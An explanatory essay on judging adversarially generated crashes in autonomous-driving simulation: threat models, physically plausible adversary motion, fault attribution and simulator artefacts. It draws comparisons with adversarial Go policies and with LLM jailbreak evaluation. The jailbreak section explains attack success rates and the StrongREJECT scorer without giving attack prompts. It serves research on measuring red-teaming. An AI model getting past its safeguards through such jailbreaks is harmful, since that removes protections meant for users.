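# When an adversarially generated crash counts as a genuine failure of a driving policy

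## What a generated crash is and why its meaning is disputed

A generated crash is a simulated collision that a search procedure produces by changing how other road users behave until a self-driving vehicle crashes. Developers and researchers use these crashes to look for weaknesses before the vehicles reach public roads, where serious events are rare and slow to collect. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that showing by mileage alone that an autonomous vehicle is safe would take more than 11 billion miles. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) reports a search that found about 136 collisions per simulated hour. The dispute is over how many generated crashes are evidence against the driving software.

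A driving policy is the software that turns what a vehicle perceives into steering and speed, and the vehicle it controls is called the ego vehicle. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe two common designs. A modular system has separate stages for sensing, perception, planning and control, while an end-to-end system goes directly from sensor data to control of the vehicle. Many crash searches leave out the sensors. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, present a method called STRIVE that gives the policy the true past positions of the surrounding vehicles. The crashes STRIVE finds therefore come from the prediction of what others will do, from planning or from control, and not from a car that the cameras missed.

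### Simulated traffic and the adversary

A simulator has to supply the other road users, and the simplest way is to replay a recording. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) introduced nuPlan, a benchmark with 1,282 hours of human driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Its simulator can place the ego vehicle in a recorded scene and move every other car along its recorded path. This works while the policy drives roughly as the human did. If the policy slows down where the human kept going, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the ego vehicle.

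For this reason nuPlan also offers reactive traffic. The cars follow the centre of their lane and set their speed by the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps a car at a safe distance from whatever is ahead. Karnchanachari and colleagues report that this reduces false collisions and lets scenes run for longer. They still replay the recorded movements of pedestrians and cyclists, because those road users are often uncooperative and hard to model.

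Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, measured how badly replay can go wrong. They took scenes from nuPlan and used a planning model to propose drives in which the ego vehicle departed from the recording by taking a different turn, lateral position or speed. By rule and then by hand, they selected 2,636 scenes in which the departure forced nearby traffic to respond but a reasonable response would still have prevented a collision. When they replayed the other vehicles unchanged, at least one collided with the ego vehicle in 83.46% of the scenes. Because they selected the scenes for conflict, the figure does not estimate how often replay misleads in general, but it does show that a policy can accumulate many crashes that an attentive human in the other car would have prevented.

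How the simulated cars react also matters. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the formula-driven cars with ones driven by a neural network, and scores the same kinds of planner in both kinds of traffic. One model in its comparison generates each car's trajectory all at once, without updating it from frame to frame. That model responded poorly to the ego vehicle and raised the risk of cars actively driving into others.

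An adversary is a road user whose behaviour a program has optimised to make the ego vehicle crash. STRIVE, for example, starts from a recorded scene and keeps the past fixed. A neural network trained on real traffic represents each vehicle's future as a short list of numbers, so a small change to the list gives a slightly different trajectory. In each round, the program turns the lists into trajectories, lets the policy drive through the resulting scene, and computes how close the ego vehicle came to the others. It then adjusts the lists to reduce the distance between the ego vehicle and the one most likely to hit it, while penalising trajectories that the network rates as improbable. Rempe and colleagues found that a strong penalty made collisions hard to produce, because the training recordings contained none. They therefore reduced it nearly to zero for whichever vehicle was closest to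 hitting the ego vehicle, which means the traffic model has the least influence on how the car that causes the crash drives.

### Why a bare collision rate is ambiguous

The usual summary of such a search is the collision rate, the share of generated scenarios that end in a crash, which depends on the search as well as on the driving. Ghazal and colleagues compared three generators on the same highway map in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and found collision rates of 64.03%, 79.09% and 90.79%. The highest rate came from their own generator, in which one language model writes the scenarios and a stronger one intervenes when progress stalls. They then examined the last two seconds before each crash to see whether the ego vehicle had room to swerve or enough distance to stop. About 60% of the crashes passed this check, which they call a heuristic and weak evidence of a correctable fault.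 That figure averages 39.80% and 80.27% from two experimental set-ups with different rules for the ego vehicle's speed.

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a collision count mixes failures of the driving system with crashes that depend on adversary motion no real car could perform and crashes no human driver could reasonably have avoided. The count can also include crashes the other party caused and crashes that require physically possible behaviour that human drivers hardly ever show. A collision rate of 90% is equally compatible with a policy that drives badly in ordinary traffic and with a competent policy facing a search that found a reliable way to ram it.

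The other party can cause a large share of generated crashes. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) searched over a pedestrian's movements at a crosswalk and the noise in the car's sensors. The car was not at fault in most of the collisions they found. In one typical case, it slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side as it passed.

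Li and colleagues gathered counts of the same kind from earlier studies. In one study, which placed other cars at random and moved them at constant speed, all 1,109 accidents were attributed to those cars. A manual review of 192 accidents from the generator AV-Fuzzer attributed 151 to the other vehicles. For the generator DriveFuzz, the count was 10 of 31. Of 104 accidents from random starting positions in CARLA, 25 could not be blamed on the ego vehicle. The studies tested different policies and used their own criteria of responsibility, so these shares cannot be used to rank the generators. Because the shares range from about a quarter to all of the accidents, no fixed discount can convert a collision rate into a rate of genuine failures, meaning generated crashes that pass whatever tests the tester has chosen.

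A tester can count too many crashes as failures, or too few. Li and colleagues call it false rejection when a vehicle fails a test that lies beyond its nominal capabilities, for instance because it would have had to brake harder than it can. False acceptance is the opposite mistake, in which a vehicle passes only because the criterion is too loose. A tester who blames every awkward crash on the adversary makes this second mistake.

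### Defect, risk and blame

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a failure as any violation of a stated safety property. If the property is that the ego vehicle never touches another road user, every generated crash is a failure. In practice, people use the word to mean a defect to repair, a contribution to risk on the road, or blame, and a crash can be a failure in one sense but not another.

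The survey's notation makes the difference between defect and risk exact. Let x stand for everything the other road users do during a scene, f(x) for what then happens in the simulator, and ψ for the safety property. Falsification is the task of finding any x for which f(x) violates ψ. It suits the hunt for defects, and the likelihood of x plays no part in it. Risk needs one more ingredient, a probability distribution p(x) that describes how often road users really behave in each way. The failure probability is then

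P_fail = E[ 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} ],

the average, over behaviour that follows p, of a quantity equal to 1 when the property fails and 0 when it holds. Between the two stands the search for the most likely failure, which looks for the x with the highest p(x) among those that violate ψ.

An engineer who wants to repair a defect has to know that better driving was possible. Rempe and colleagues call a scenario unsolvable if even an ideal driver would have crashed, and regard such scenarios as useless for evaluating or training a policy. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) applies the same idea to training. Its method reruns each candidate adversary trajectory with an expert driver controlling the ego vehicle, and uses the outcome to sort the candidates into solvable and unsolvable. A rare scenario can still be useful to the engineer, because it can expose a programming error that also affects common ones.

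A risk estimate depends mostly on how often crashes occur and hardly at all on whether they were avoidable. People are hurt in unavoidable crashes too, so the estimate should include them, weighted by frequency. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) built separate tests for competence and risk and applied both to the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe. The competence test has 14 set scenarios, including cut-ins and car-following. Each case is run three times, and a collision in any run counts as a failure. (The paper's abstract reports six passes and its body eight.) The risk test simulated everyday traffic with dangerous manoeuvres made more frequent than in reality, then corrected statistically for the increase. The estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, about 1,000 times that of an average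 human driver. The competence test does not estimate a crash rate, but it shows developers where to look, including particular roundabouts the system could not get through, which the crash rate alone would not have revealed.

Assigning blame for a crash requires a rule that someone broke. Many benchmarks take theirs from nuPlan, which scores planners on avoiding at-fault collisions rather than all collisions. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) follows nuPlan's categories and assigns fault by the type of contact, so a car that hits the ego vehicle from behind is normally to blame. Corso and colleagues used a different rule in their crosswalk search, rewarding it only for collisions in which the car had responded improperly to danger. The search then found different crashes, including one in which sensor noise led the car to drive on without stopping for a pedestrian directly in front of it.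 The meaning chosen for a crash can therefore affect which crashes a search finds, as well as how they are sorted afterward.

If the ego vehicle brakes hard for no reason and the car behind runs into it, the other driver is at fault under the contact rule. The needless braking is still a defect, and if it happens often, more people are hurt. Liu and colleagues say that an assessment of driving behaviour has to account for secondary collisions of this sort. If an oncoming car swerves across the centre line too close for the ego vehicle to react, the ego vehicle is neither defective nor to blame, but the crash is still part of the risk of being on that road.

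The word "responsibility" can be ambiguous in the same way. Xiao and colleagues attribute a collision to the driving system if a careful and competent driver would have avoided it in the same encounter. This is a standard of skill, and it can assign responsibility to a vehicle that had the right of way.

### A cut-in at three distances

One example can illustrate all the tests. The ego vehicle is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when another car moves into its lane ahead of it. The other car travels at a constant 12 m/s (about 43 km/h). The gap from the front of the ego vehicle to the rear of the other car when it enters the lane is 20 m, 12 m or 3.5 m. In all three cases the policy under test never brakes or steers, and the ego vehicle hits the other car at a closing speed of 8 m/s. The time to impact is the gap divided by the closing speed.

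| Gap at entry | Time to impact | Distance the ego vehicle covers before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2.5 s | 50 m |
| 12 m | 1.5 s | 30 m |
| 3.5 m | 0.44 s | 8.75 m |

Reducing a cut-in to so few numbers is normal practice. Liu and colleagues described each cut-in by the relative speed and distance between the two cars at the start, and had the other car change lanes at constant speed. They compared the braking each case requires with how human drivers braked in recorded cut-ins, and sorted the cases into five classes from trivial to infeasible.

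Counted simply, the policy crashed in all three cases. Each time it did nothing, and the impact was identical, including the closing speed. Only the time before contact differs, at 2.5, 1.5 and 0.44 seconds. Someone looking for defects will want to know what a policy that did brake could have achieved in that time. A risk analyst will ask how often drivers pull in at each of these distances while travelling 8 m/s slower than the car behind. Blame depends on whether the other driver was entitled to the space when they entered it.

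### The order of the tests

The tests have a natural order because several depend on the result of an earlier one. The tester first decides whether the adversary represents a careless driver, a deliberate attacker or only a device for stress-testing, since each calls for different limits on its behaviour. The tester then checks that the crash could happen outside the simulator, with motion that a real vehicle could perform and without artefacts such as replayed cars that ignore the ego vehicle. If it could, the next step is to search for an ego trajectory that avoids the collision. The solution rate is the share of crashes for which one exists. Such a trajectory may still require superhuman reactions, so the tester reruns the crash with a reference driver, a fixed model of human driving with set delays and braking, to obtain the attribution rate. Finally, the tester applies rules of fault,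 which range from simple ones based on the vehicles' positions and manoeuvres to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal set of safe distances and required responses.

The likelihood of the other road users' behaviour comes after these because it affects how much a crash should weigh, but not whether the policy drove badly. Near misses, which a collision count leaves out, then need their own threshold. The last step is weighting by probable injury, usually using delta-v, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the impact. A tester who cares about risk as well as defects should label crashes at each stage instead of deleting them, because an unavoidable crash needs no repair to the policy but still belongs in the estimate of harm.

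## Deciding what the adversary stands for

A crash search moves another car around until the ego vehicle hits something, but the procedure doesn't determine whom that car represents. It could represent a driver who wants a collision, a driver who makes a mistake, or no one, serving only as a way to reach situations that the policy handles badly. The tester has to choose, because the same crash can be a fair test under one interpretation and meaningless under another.

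Security researchers call such a choice a threat model. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) say a threat model for a machine-learning system must specify the attacker's goal and knowledge of the system, the inputs the attacker can produce, and whether the attacker moves before or after the defender. They also ask that a threat model be non-trivial, meaning that neither side has a practical method that always succeeds.

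An attacker can adapt to the driving policy, but a careless driver makes the same mistakes whatever software controls the car behind. A crash search adjusts the adversary according to how the policy responds, which is realistic for an attacker who could study the policy equally closely. If the adversary stands for a careless driver, the optimisation is only a quick way of finding mistakes that people make anyway, and the tester still has to check that people do make them, for example with a statistical model of recorded traffic.

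| The adversary stands for | What it may do | Is a deliberate ramming a fair test? |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker | Anything a real driver could do on purpose | Yes |
| A careless driver | Mistakes that people make in traffic | No |
| A search device | Whatever leads to a situation that exposes a defect | No |

In the cut-in example, the car that pulls in 3.5 m ahead leaves the policy 0.44 seconds before impact. If the car represents an attacker, the test is fair but close to trivial, since a driver who wants this collision can nearly always cause it. If it represents a careless driver, the crash counts only if people do pull in that close while travelling 8 m/s slower. If it is a device for finding faults in the policy, it reveals very little, because the policy had almost no time to do anything wrong. The cut-in at 20 m is far more informative for that purpose, because the policy did nothing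 for 2.5 seconds, which is a fault regardless of who was driving the other car.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to build an adversary that stays within acceptable driving. They placed it near the ego vehicle on a simulated three-lane highway and trained it by reinforcement learning. It earned a reward when the ego vehicle was at fault in a crash with any car, and a larger one if the ego vehicle had not tried to avoid the crash. It was penalized when another car was at fault. They then ran the driving policy for a million episodes with the adversary and a million without it. With ten cars on the road, the adversary increased the number of crashes in which the ego vehicle was at fault and took no evasive action from 0 to 821.

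Despite the penalty, the same results include 657 crashes in a category that the paper's definitions assign to the other car, although its text counts the category among the ego vehicle's own. The fault rule also used only one moment before impact. If neither car was on a lane marking at that moment, the rear car was at fault, so the ego vehicle could be blamed even when the adversary had just finished a reckless cut-in.

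### The pixel budget in image classification

Researchers who attack image classifiers usually fix validity with a budget. They take a picture x with the correct label y and look for a small change δ that makes the classifier's error as large as possible:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ < ε.

Here L measures the error, ‖δ‖ measures how much the pixels have changed, and ε is the largest change allowed. If ε is small enough, a human still sees the same thing in the picture, so the original label holds without anyone checking each altered picture, and any different answer from the classifier is a mistake.

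Gilmer and colleagues accepted that there may be good scientific reasons to study image changes that people cannot detect, but disputed their relevance to security. They looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need such a change and found no compelling case. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign has cruder and more reliable means than a subtle alteration. Measuring a change by its pixel differences also poorly reflects what people see. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most pictures it counts as a large change.

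In driving, the budget corresponds to limits on the adversary's motion, such as a cap on its acceleration or its distance from a recorded path, and these limits can be just as arbitrary. A cap of one metre on sideways deviation would forbid an ordinary lane change, which takes several metres, but would allow a drift over the centre line into oncoming traffic. A limit has to follow from what the adversary stands for, because a number chosen for ease of computation may describe neither an attacker nor a careless driver.

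Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for a result in which a system appears to resist a stronger attacker better than a weaker one. Since the stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one, the result usually means the stronger attack was badly carried out. The same check applies to crash searches. If a search finds fewer crashes after the tester loosens the limits on the adversary, it has probably got stuck, and the lower number is not evidence that the policy is safe.

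### The Go program that amateurs could have saved

The rules of Go already limit what an opponent can do, so researchers needed another way to show that an attack had found a weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it could have done so by being a better player. The researchers therefore checked whether weak humans could beat the adversary, even though it beat KataGo and KataGo beats strong humans. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the adversary, which ranked at about novice level over more than 2,300 games on a public server.

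The adversary wins by steering the game towards a kind of position that KataGo misjudges. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo had a large lead and, until move 189, could have saved a threatened group of stones with straightforward moves. The researchers thought someone who had played for only a few months might have found those moves.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, turned this observation into a definition. A system is human-robust in a given environment if an all-knowing observer could never get substantially better results by handing some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The person would have to do better intentionally, without hindsight, and consistently, which excludes lucky guesses. The observer chooses the moment, so the person need not know in advance where the system is weak. None of the Go programs they tested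 met this standard, and they estimated that an amateur could defend against the attacks virtually every time.

The amateur's success corresponds to avoidability in driving, which a tester checks by rerunning the crash with a substitute driver in control of the ego vehicle. The Go definition shows that the tester has to decide when the substitute takes over and how much it knows. A substitute that drives from the start of the scene may avoid the crash because it was going more slowly, and so never face the emergency. One that takes over at the cut-in has to brake. The same crash can therefore count as avoidable in one rerun and unavoidable in the other.

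The definition must also specify which opponents count. Tseng and colleagues imagine a near-omnipotent opponent that always beats the program but gives up as soon as it detects a person taking over. No program could meet the definition against that opponent. An unbeatable opponent that never gives up doesn't cause this problem, because the person would lose too. By the same reasoning, a ramming that no substitute driver could escape would not count against a driving policy.

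In one attempt to repair the Go program KataGo, researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The final version reliably beat most of the earlier adversaries. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on that version, still beat it in 81% of games at a moderate search setting. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were variations on one strategy. A hundred generated crashes may likewise come from one defect in a driving policy, and the policy may still have that defect after it stops crashing in those hundred scenes.

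Even in Go, whether an attack succeeds depends on which rules are used. An earlier adversary got KataGo to end the game too soon, when the scoring rules for computer Go gave the adversary more points. Human players would normally have agreed which stones were lost before scoring, and KataGo might then have won. Wang and colleagues counted these games as defeats because KataGo was trained and configured to play by the computer rules.

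### When a jailbreak produces nothing harmful

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. The usual summary is the attack success rate, the share of requests for which the jailbreak works, and many studies counted any response that was not an explicit refusal. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed how much this overstates success. Their own evaluator uses a second language model, which judges whether the response was a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it was. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

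(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" equals 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A vague or incoherent answer scores near zero, just as a refusal scores zero. They compared automatic evaluators with human ratings of 1,361 responses. Searching for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average on the same 0 to 1 scale, and their evaluator by 0.01.

The choice of evaluator can reverse a conclusion. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight types of attack on three models. One type had the highest success rate of the eight, 96.0%, when they searched for refusal phrases, and the lowest, 2.7%, when a language model applied the StrongREJECT criteria. When they read the 50 final responses from one of the models, 31 only restated the request. They also warn that disagreement between two evaluators does not show which is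 wrong, and the accuracy checks on the original StrongREJECT evaluator do not cover the different model they used.

A collision count, like a search for refusal phrases, records that something happened but not whether it revealed anything. Making more attempts inflates both. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, which would succeed at least once in 90 attempts about 60% of the time. A crash search that may try each scene 90 times will likewise report a higher collision rate than one that gets a single try, even if the policy is the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many claims about which system is safer or which attack is stronger are based on rates that do not measure the same thing.

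A tester also cannot measure the share of empty successes once and reuse it. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that jailbreaks could cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found average losses of 33.1% for a weaker model and 7.7% for a stronger one.

### Why traffic has no fixed label

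Adversarial driving differs from adversarial image classification in how the correct answer is determined. A picture of a cat shows a cat whatever the classifier outputs, but who should have yielded in traffic depends on what both drivers did.

Suppose a car pulls in 12 m ahead of the ego vehicle at 12 m/s. The ego vehicle would reach it in 1.5 seconds if travelling at 20 m/s, or in 4 seconds if travelling at 15 m/s. The other driver's manoeuvre is identical, but it looks reckless in the first case and fairly ordinary in the second. If the speed limit was 15 m/s, much of the responsibility in the first case shifts to the ego vehicle, although the other car entered its lane.

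Keeping the perturbation small therefore does not preserve the label in driving the way it does for images. Moving a car slightly, or letting it reach a junction half a second earlier, can change who had priority. The label also depends on local law. In the highway experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 504 of the 821 worst crashes happened when the ego vehicle and another car entered the middle lane from opposite sides. Both cars were at fault, but the researchers applied a rule in Chinese traffic law and held the ego vehicle mainly responsible because it came from the left.

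Go and jailbreaks differ from traffic in other ways. A Go opponent is supposed to try to win and can make only legal moves, whereas other drivers normally try to avoid a collision, and one who causes it on purpose breaks the law and may be hurt too. A researcher can discard a jailbreak that yields only nonsense because its content is harmless, but an unavoidable crash still belongs in a risk estimate.

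### Whether to keep crashes caused by hostile drivers

One argument for counting unlikely crashes as failures is that an attacker can make a rare situation common. The creator of the Go program KataGo suggested that programs like it struggle with a particular shape of stones that seldom appears in normal play, but the adversary produced it consistently. An estimate based on ordinary games would have badly understated how often the weakness would matter. Human experts then learned to exploit it by hand, and it worked against other Go programs too. Cars running identical software could likewise share a weakness, and recordings of normal traffic would not show how often people would exploit it once they knew of it.

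Hostile behaviour can also expose a defect that matters without any hostility. Vandals and wind can both knock over stop signs, and Gilmer and colleagues note that a self-driving car has to cope with a missing sign whatever the cause. A hostile driver also doesn't necessarily want a crash. Someone who pulls in front of a driverless taxi to make it stop is counting on it to brake. If it brakes so abruptly that the car behind hits it, the policy may have a fault that would also show up in innocent situations.

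One counterargument is that developers design and test for mostly lawful traffic. Li and colleagues define nominal conditions, those in which a vehicle is meant to operate, to exclude malicious attacks, flat tyres and brake failures. They also assume that all other road users obey the traffic rules. On this view, a crash caused by a hostile driver belongs in a separate test programme with its own methods, and counting it as an ordinary failure would wrongly reject the policy.

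Crashes with hostile drivers are worth reporting separately, but assuming that other drivers obey the rules excludes too much. A driver who cuts in without looking also breaks the rules, and a policy that copes only with lawful drivers is not ready for a public road. A simulated car's path does not reveal whether it represents error or intent, so the tester has to decide that before the search begins. If the ego vehicle had room to escape a hostile driver and did not use it, the developer still has a defect to fix.

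## Checking that the crash could happen outside the simulator

After deciding what the adversary represents, the tester has to exclude crashes that could happen only in a simulator. A simulated car can change direction faster than real tyres would allow, ignore a vehicle directly in front of it, or start a few metres from an impact. The tester looks for these crashes before judging blame because the later tests don't check whether the adversary's motion and the simulator's physics are realistic.

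### Motion a real car could perform

The simplest check covers only the adversary's path. When Xiao and colleagues evaluated their crash generator, CARS, they checked this path against three limits: 7 m/s² for speeding up or braking, 12.65 m/s³ for jerk, and 3.0 m/s² for lateral acceleration. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, matters because brakes and engines need time to build up force. At the jerk limit, a car takes just over half a second to go from coasting to braking at 7 m/s².

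The metric is the share of time steps in which the adversary broke at least one limit, computed for each scenario and then averaged over all scenarios. A scenario with violations in 6 of 60 steps scores 10%, however far the adversary exceeded the limits.

CARS was compared with three other generators, STRIVE, SafeSim and Bezier-CAT, on nuScenes, a set of urban driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. SafeSim produces the adversary's motion with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a path step by step. Bezier-CAT uses rules to send the adversary along a curve that intercepts the ego vehicle.

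| Generator | Time steps breaking a limit | Peak acceleration or braking (m/s²) | Peak jerk (m/s³) | Avoidable crashes with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 36.39% | 6.12 | 41.52 | 3 of 30 |
| SafeSim | 12.94% | 6.61 | 24.90 | 0 of 13 |
| Bezier-CAT | 73.08% | 28.93 | 57.43 | 0 of 121 |
| CARS | 0.04% | 2.26 | 8.49 | 352 of 362 |

The peaks are averages of each scenario's highest value. The last column covers only crashes that the paper's main reference driver would have avoided. The generators also differ widely in how many of their crashes meet that condition.

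Bezier-CAT's adversaries reached almost three times the acceleration of gravity, which no ordinary car can do. The other two rivals are less clear-cut because their average peak acceleration is below the limit. Most of their violations must therefore come from jerk and, for STRIVE, also from lateral acceleration. All 13 of SafeSim's avoidable crashes contained at least one violation, even though its figure was only 12.94%. When Xiao and colleagues allowed violations in up to 10% of the time steps, 8 of the 13 passed, so a tester has to report the tolerance along with the result. If a crash fails narrowly, the tester may be able to repair it by smoothing the adversary's path until it stays within the limits and running the scene again.

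This comparison comes from the CARS paper itself, which used its own planner as the system under test. Bezier-CAT is the paper's simplified method inspired by CAT, a published generator, so its 73.08% is not a measurement of CAT. The SafeSim result rests on very few crashes, about 29 if the 44.8% that the paper reports as avoidable is 13 of them. The gap between 0.04% and the other figures is too large for these points to explain, but another laboratory could get different figures for the rival methods.

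A simulator log usually holds positions, so the tester has to difference them three times to obtain jerk. With positions 0.1 seconds apart, an error of one centimetre in a single position can shift the computed jerk by 30 m/s³, more than twice the limit. Xiao and colleagues estimate that position noise alone produces a jerk of about 20 m/s³ even when a car moves smoothly. They therefore smoothed every path from all the generators over seven frames before computing jerk. Without such smoothing, a tester could reject realistic crashes because of rounding errors, but too much smoothing hides real jolts.

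Cars can exceed these limits, and some motions within the limits are impossible for some cars or on some road surfaces. Xiao and colleagues took the acceleration and jerk limits from UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, and the lateral acceleration limit from a proposal to amend UN rules on steering equipment. Many cars can brake harder than 7 m/s² on dry asphalt, and a driver who swerves in an emergency can exceed 3.0 m/s² sideways. Even driving round a roundabout of 20 m radius at 8 m/s (29 km/h) produces a lateral acceleration of 3.2 m/s², though the researchers subtracted the part due to the curve in their roundabout recordings. But few family cars can gain speed at 7 m/s², which would take them to 100 km/h in four seconds, and a car cannot accelerate or brake that hard on ice.

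Xiao and colleagues still have a good reason to use the regulation's figures. They later test whether the regulation's model of a careful driver would have avoided the crash, and that model assumes the car ahead brakes at no more than 7 m/s². If the adversary brakes harder than that, they say, the result loses its regulatory meaning.

Physical possibility is a weak standard. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy for the nuPlan benchmark and limited its braking to 3.2 m/s², a value they derived from a large set of recorded human drives. An adversary can brake twice as hard and still pass a check for physical possibility, because the check doesn't measure how likely people are to drive that way.

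In the cut-in example, the other car holds a constant 12 m/s, so only its sideways motion could break a limit. Suppose it moves 3.5 m across in T seconds, and its lateral acceleration rises and falls as a sine wave. The peak is then

2π × 3.5 / T²,

which gives 2.4 m/s² for a lane change of three seconds and 5.5 m/s² for one of two seconds. The slower manoeuvre passes and the faster one fails. The gap to the ego vehicle does not appear in the formula, so the cut-ins at 20 m, 12 m and 3.5 m all get the same result. The check rules out impossible adversaries, but it provides no information about whether the ego vehicle had a chance.

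### Crashes that the simulator gets wrong

A simulator can also fail to record a crash that did happen. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *ICSFuzz* that the collision detector in the CARLA simulator sometimes misses contact between vehicles. In one example, the corner of a car hits the rear wheel of a bicycle and knocks it over, but the detector doesn't register the collision. Their check draws a box around each road user and flags a missed collision when two boxes overlap by more than a set amount but the detector has recorded none.

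Starting from scenes that already contained a collision and changing them in small steps uncovered 10 to 20 times as many missed collisions as the crash generator DriveFuzz did. Fewer than 0.03% of the collisions that DriveFuzz finds on its own are of this kind, so they have little effect on an ordinary collision rate, but they could matter in a test of how a policy treats cyclists. A box is also only an approximation. The one around a bicycle contains a good deal of empty air, so two boxes can overlap without any contact between the objects inside them.

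Sparse logs can also miss the moment of contact. *Synthetic vs. Real* (Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, 2025) examines simulated collisions from DeepScenario, an open collection that stores each road user's position only every half second. In 122 of its 1,050 collisions, the ego vehicle did not overlap anything around it in any stored frame, because contact came between two frames or after the last. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, a gap shrinks by 4 m between frames. The researchers classified these collisions by eye and discarded one that looked unlikely to have been a collision.

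Replayed traffic is a larger source of false crashes because it cannot respond to the ego vehicle. Reactive traffic can also produce false crashes when the ego vehicle is replayed, as Jaeger and colleagues showed by running recorded human drives through nuPlan's simulator. In 1,118 scenes with replayed traffic, the human drives scored 98.8 out of 100 for avoiding collisions. When the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model instead, the score fell to 85.6, the lowest of any driver in the comparison. The human drivers had responded to what the other cars did at the time, but the replayed ego vehicle could not respond when those cars did something else.

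The recorded human drive is a useful measure of a simulator's false alarms only when the surrounding traffic matches the recording. The policy that Jaeger and colleagues trained scored 97.4 with replayed traffic and 97.1 with reactive traffic. They attribute some of its remaining collisions to cars that did not react and to cars that reacted abruptly. To check a single generated crash, a tester can rerun the scene and let every car except the adversary respond to the ego vehicle. If the crash disappears, it may have depended on a bystander car that ignored the ego vehicle. Whether the adversary should also react depends on what it represents, since an attacker would keep going.

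Some scenes are already lost when they begin. Suppose the simulation of the cut-in starts with the other car 3.5 m ahead in the ego vehicle's lane. To remove a closing speed of 8 m/s by braking at 7 m/s², the ego vehicle needs

8² / (2 × 7) ≈ 4.6 m,

even if it brakes at full force from the first instant. Braking cannot prevent this collision, and the generator created it by choosing the starting positions. Song and colleagues mention one research group that dropped all scenes with an unavoidable collision in the initial state because it considered them meaningless for testing. They do not fully agree, and note that unavoidable collisions can still be relevant. A tester who keeps such a scene can move its start back by several seconds, so that the policy gets the chance to notice the other car drifting towards its lane.

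A crash may not recur when the tester repeats the run. Results in CARLA vary between runs, and Jaeger and colleagues evaluated each trained policy three times to reduce the effect. Three reruns are enough to expose a crash that happened once by chance, but they give a poor estimate for one that happens half the time, which would recur in all three with a probability of 12.5% and in none with the same probability. An unstable crash can still come from a real defect, such as a policy that reacts in time only when the sensor noise is favourable. The tester should report how often the crash recurred instead of just keeping or deleting it.

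Rerunning requires a working simulator. DeepScenario's collisions came from SVL, a simulator whose developer stopped supporting it in 2022, and Song and colleagues had to reconstruct the scenes from description files. DeepScenario's lead developer told them that SVL could throw a vehicle into the air after a collision. Such a flaw doesn't invalidate the crash, but it would make any estimate of injury severity unreliable. Song and colleagues recommend using several simulators, because a collision that occurs in only one is a reason to examine that simulator more closely.

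### Resemblance to recorded crashes

Another check compares generated crashes with crashes on real roads. Song and colleagues compared 1,049 collisions from DeepScenario, in which the Apollo driving system drove on a map of San Francisco, with the collision reports that companies testing autonomous vehicles must file in California. Of 603 reports, they removed 67 older ones that were hard to read and 254 in which a human was driving, which left 282. They could extract only five attributes from both sources: weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision.

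The two sets had quite different proportions.

| Attribute | California reports | DeepScenario |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 86.53% | 50.81% |
| Rain | 4.97% | 49.19% |
| Rear-end collision | 63.48% | 41.37% |
| Side swipe | 17.38% | 34.60% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.36% | 10.11% |

Much of the difference in weather arises because DeepScenario's developers ran their searches about equally in sunny and rainy conditions. The California figures depend on when and where companies chose to test, which the reports do not record.

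Song and colleagues then measured how far each generated collision was from the nearest real one. They turned the five attributes into a list of zeros and ones, compressed the list to six numbers, and computed the straight-line distance between collisions. DeepScenario contained only 24 distinct combinations of attributes, and 17 of them also occurred in California. The largest distance from a generated combination to its nearest real one was 1.07, less than the 1.40 between the most isolated real combination and its nearest real neighbor. They concluded that the generated collisions resembled the real ones by this measure.

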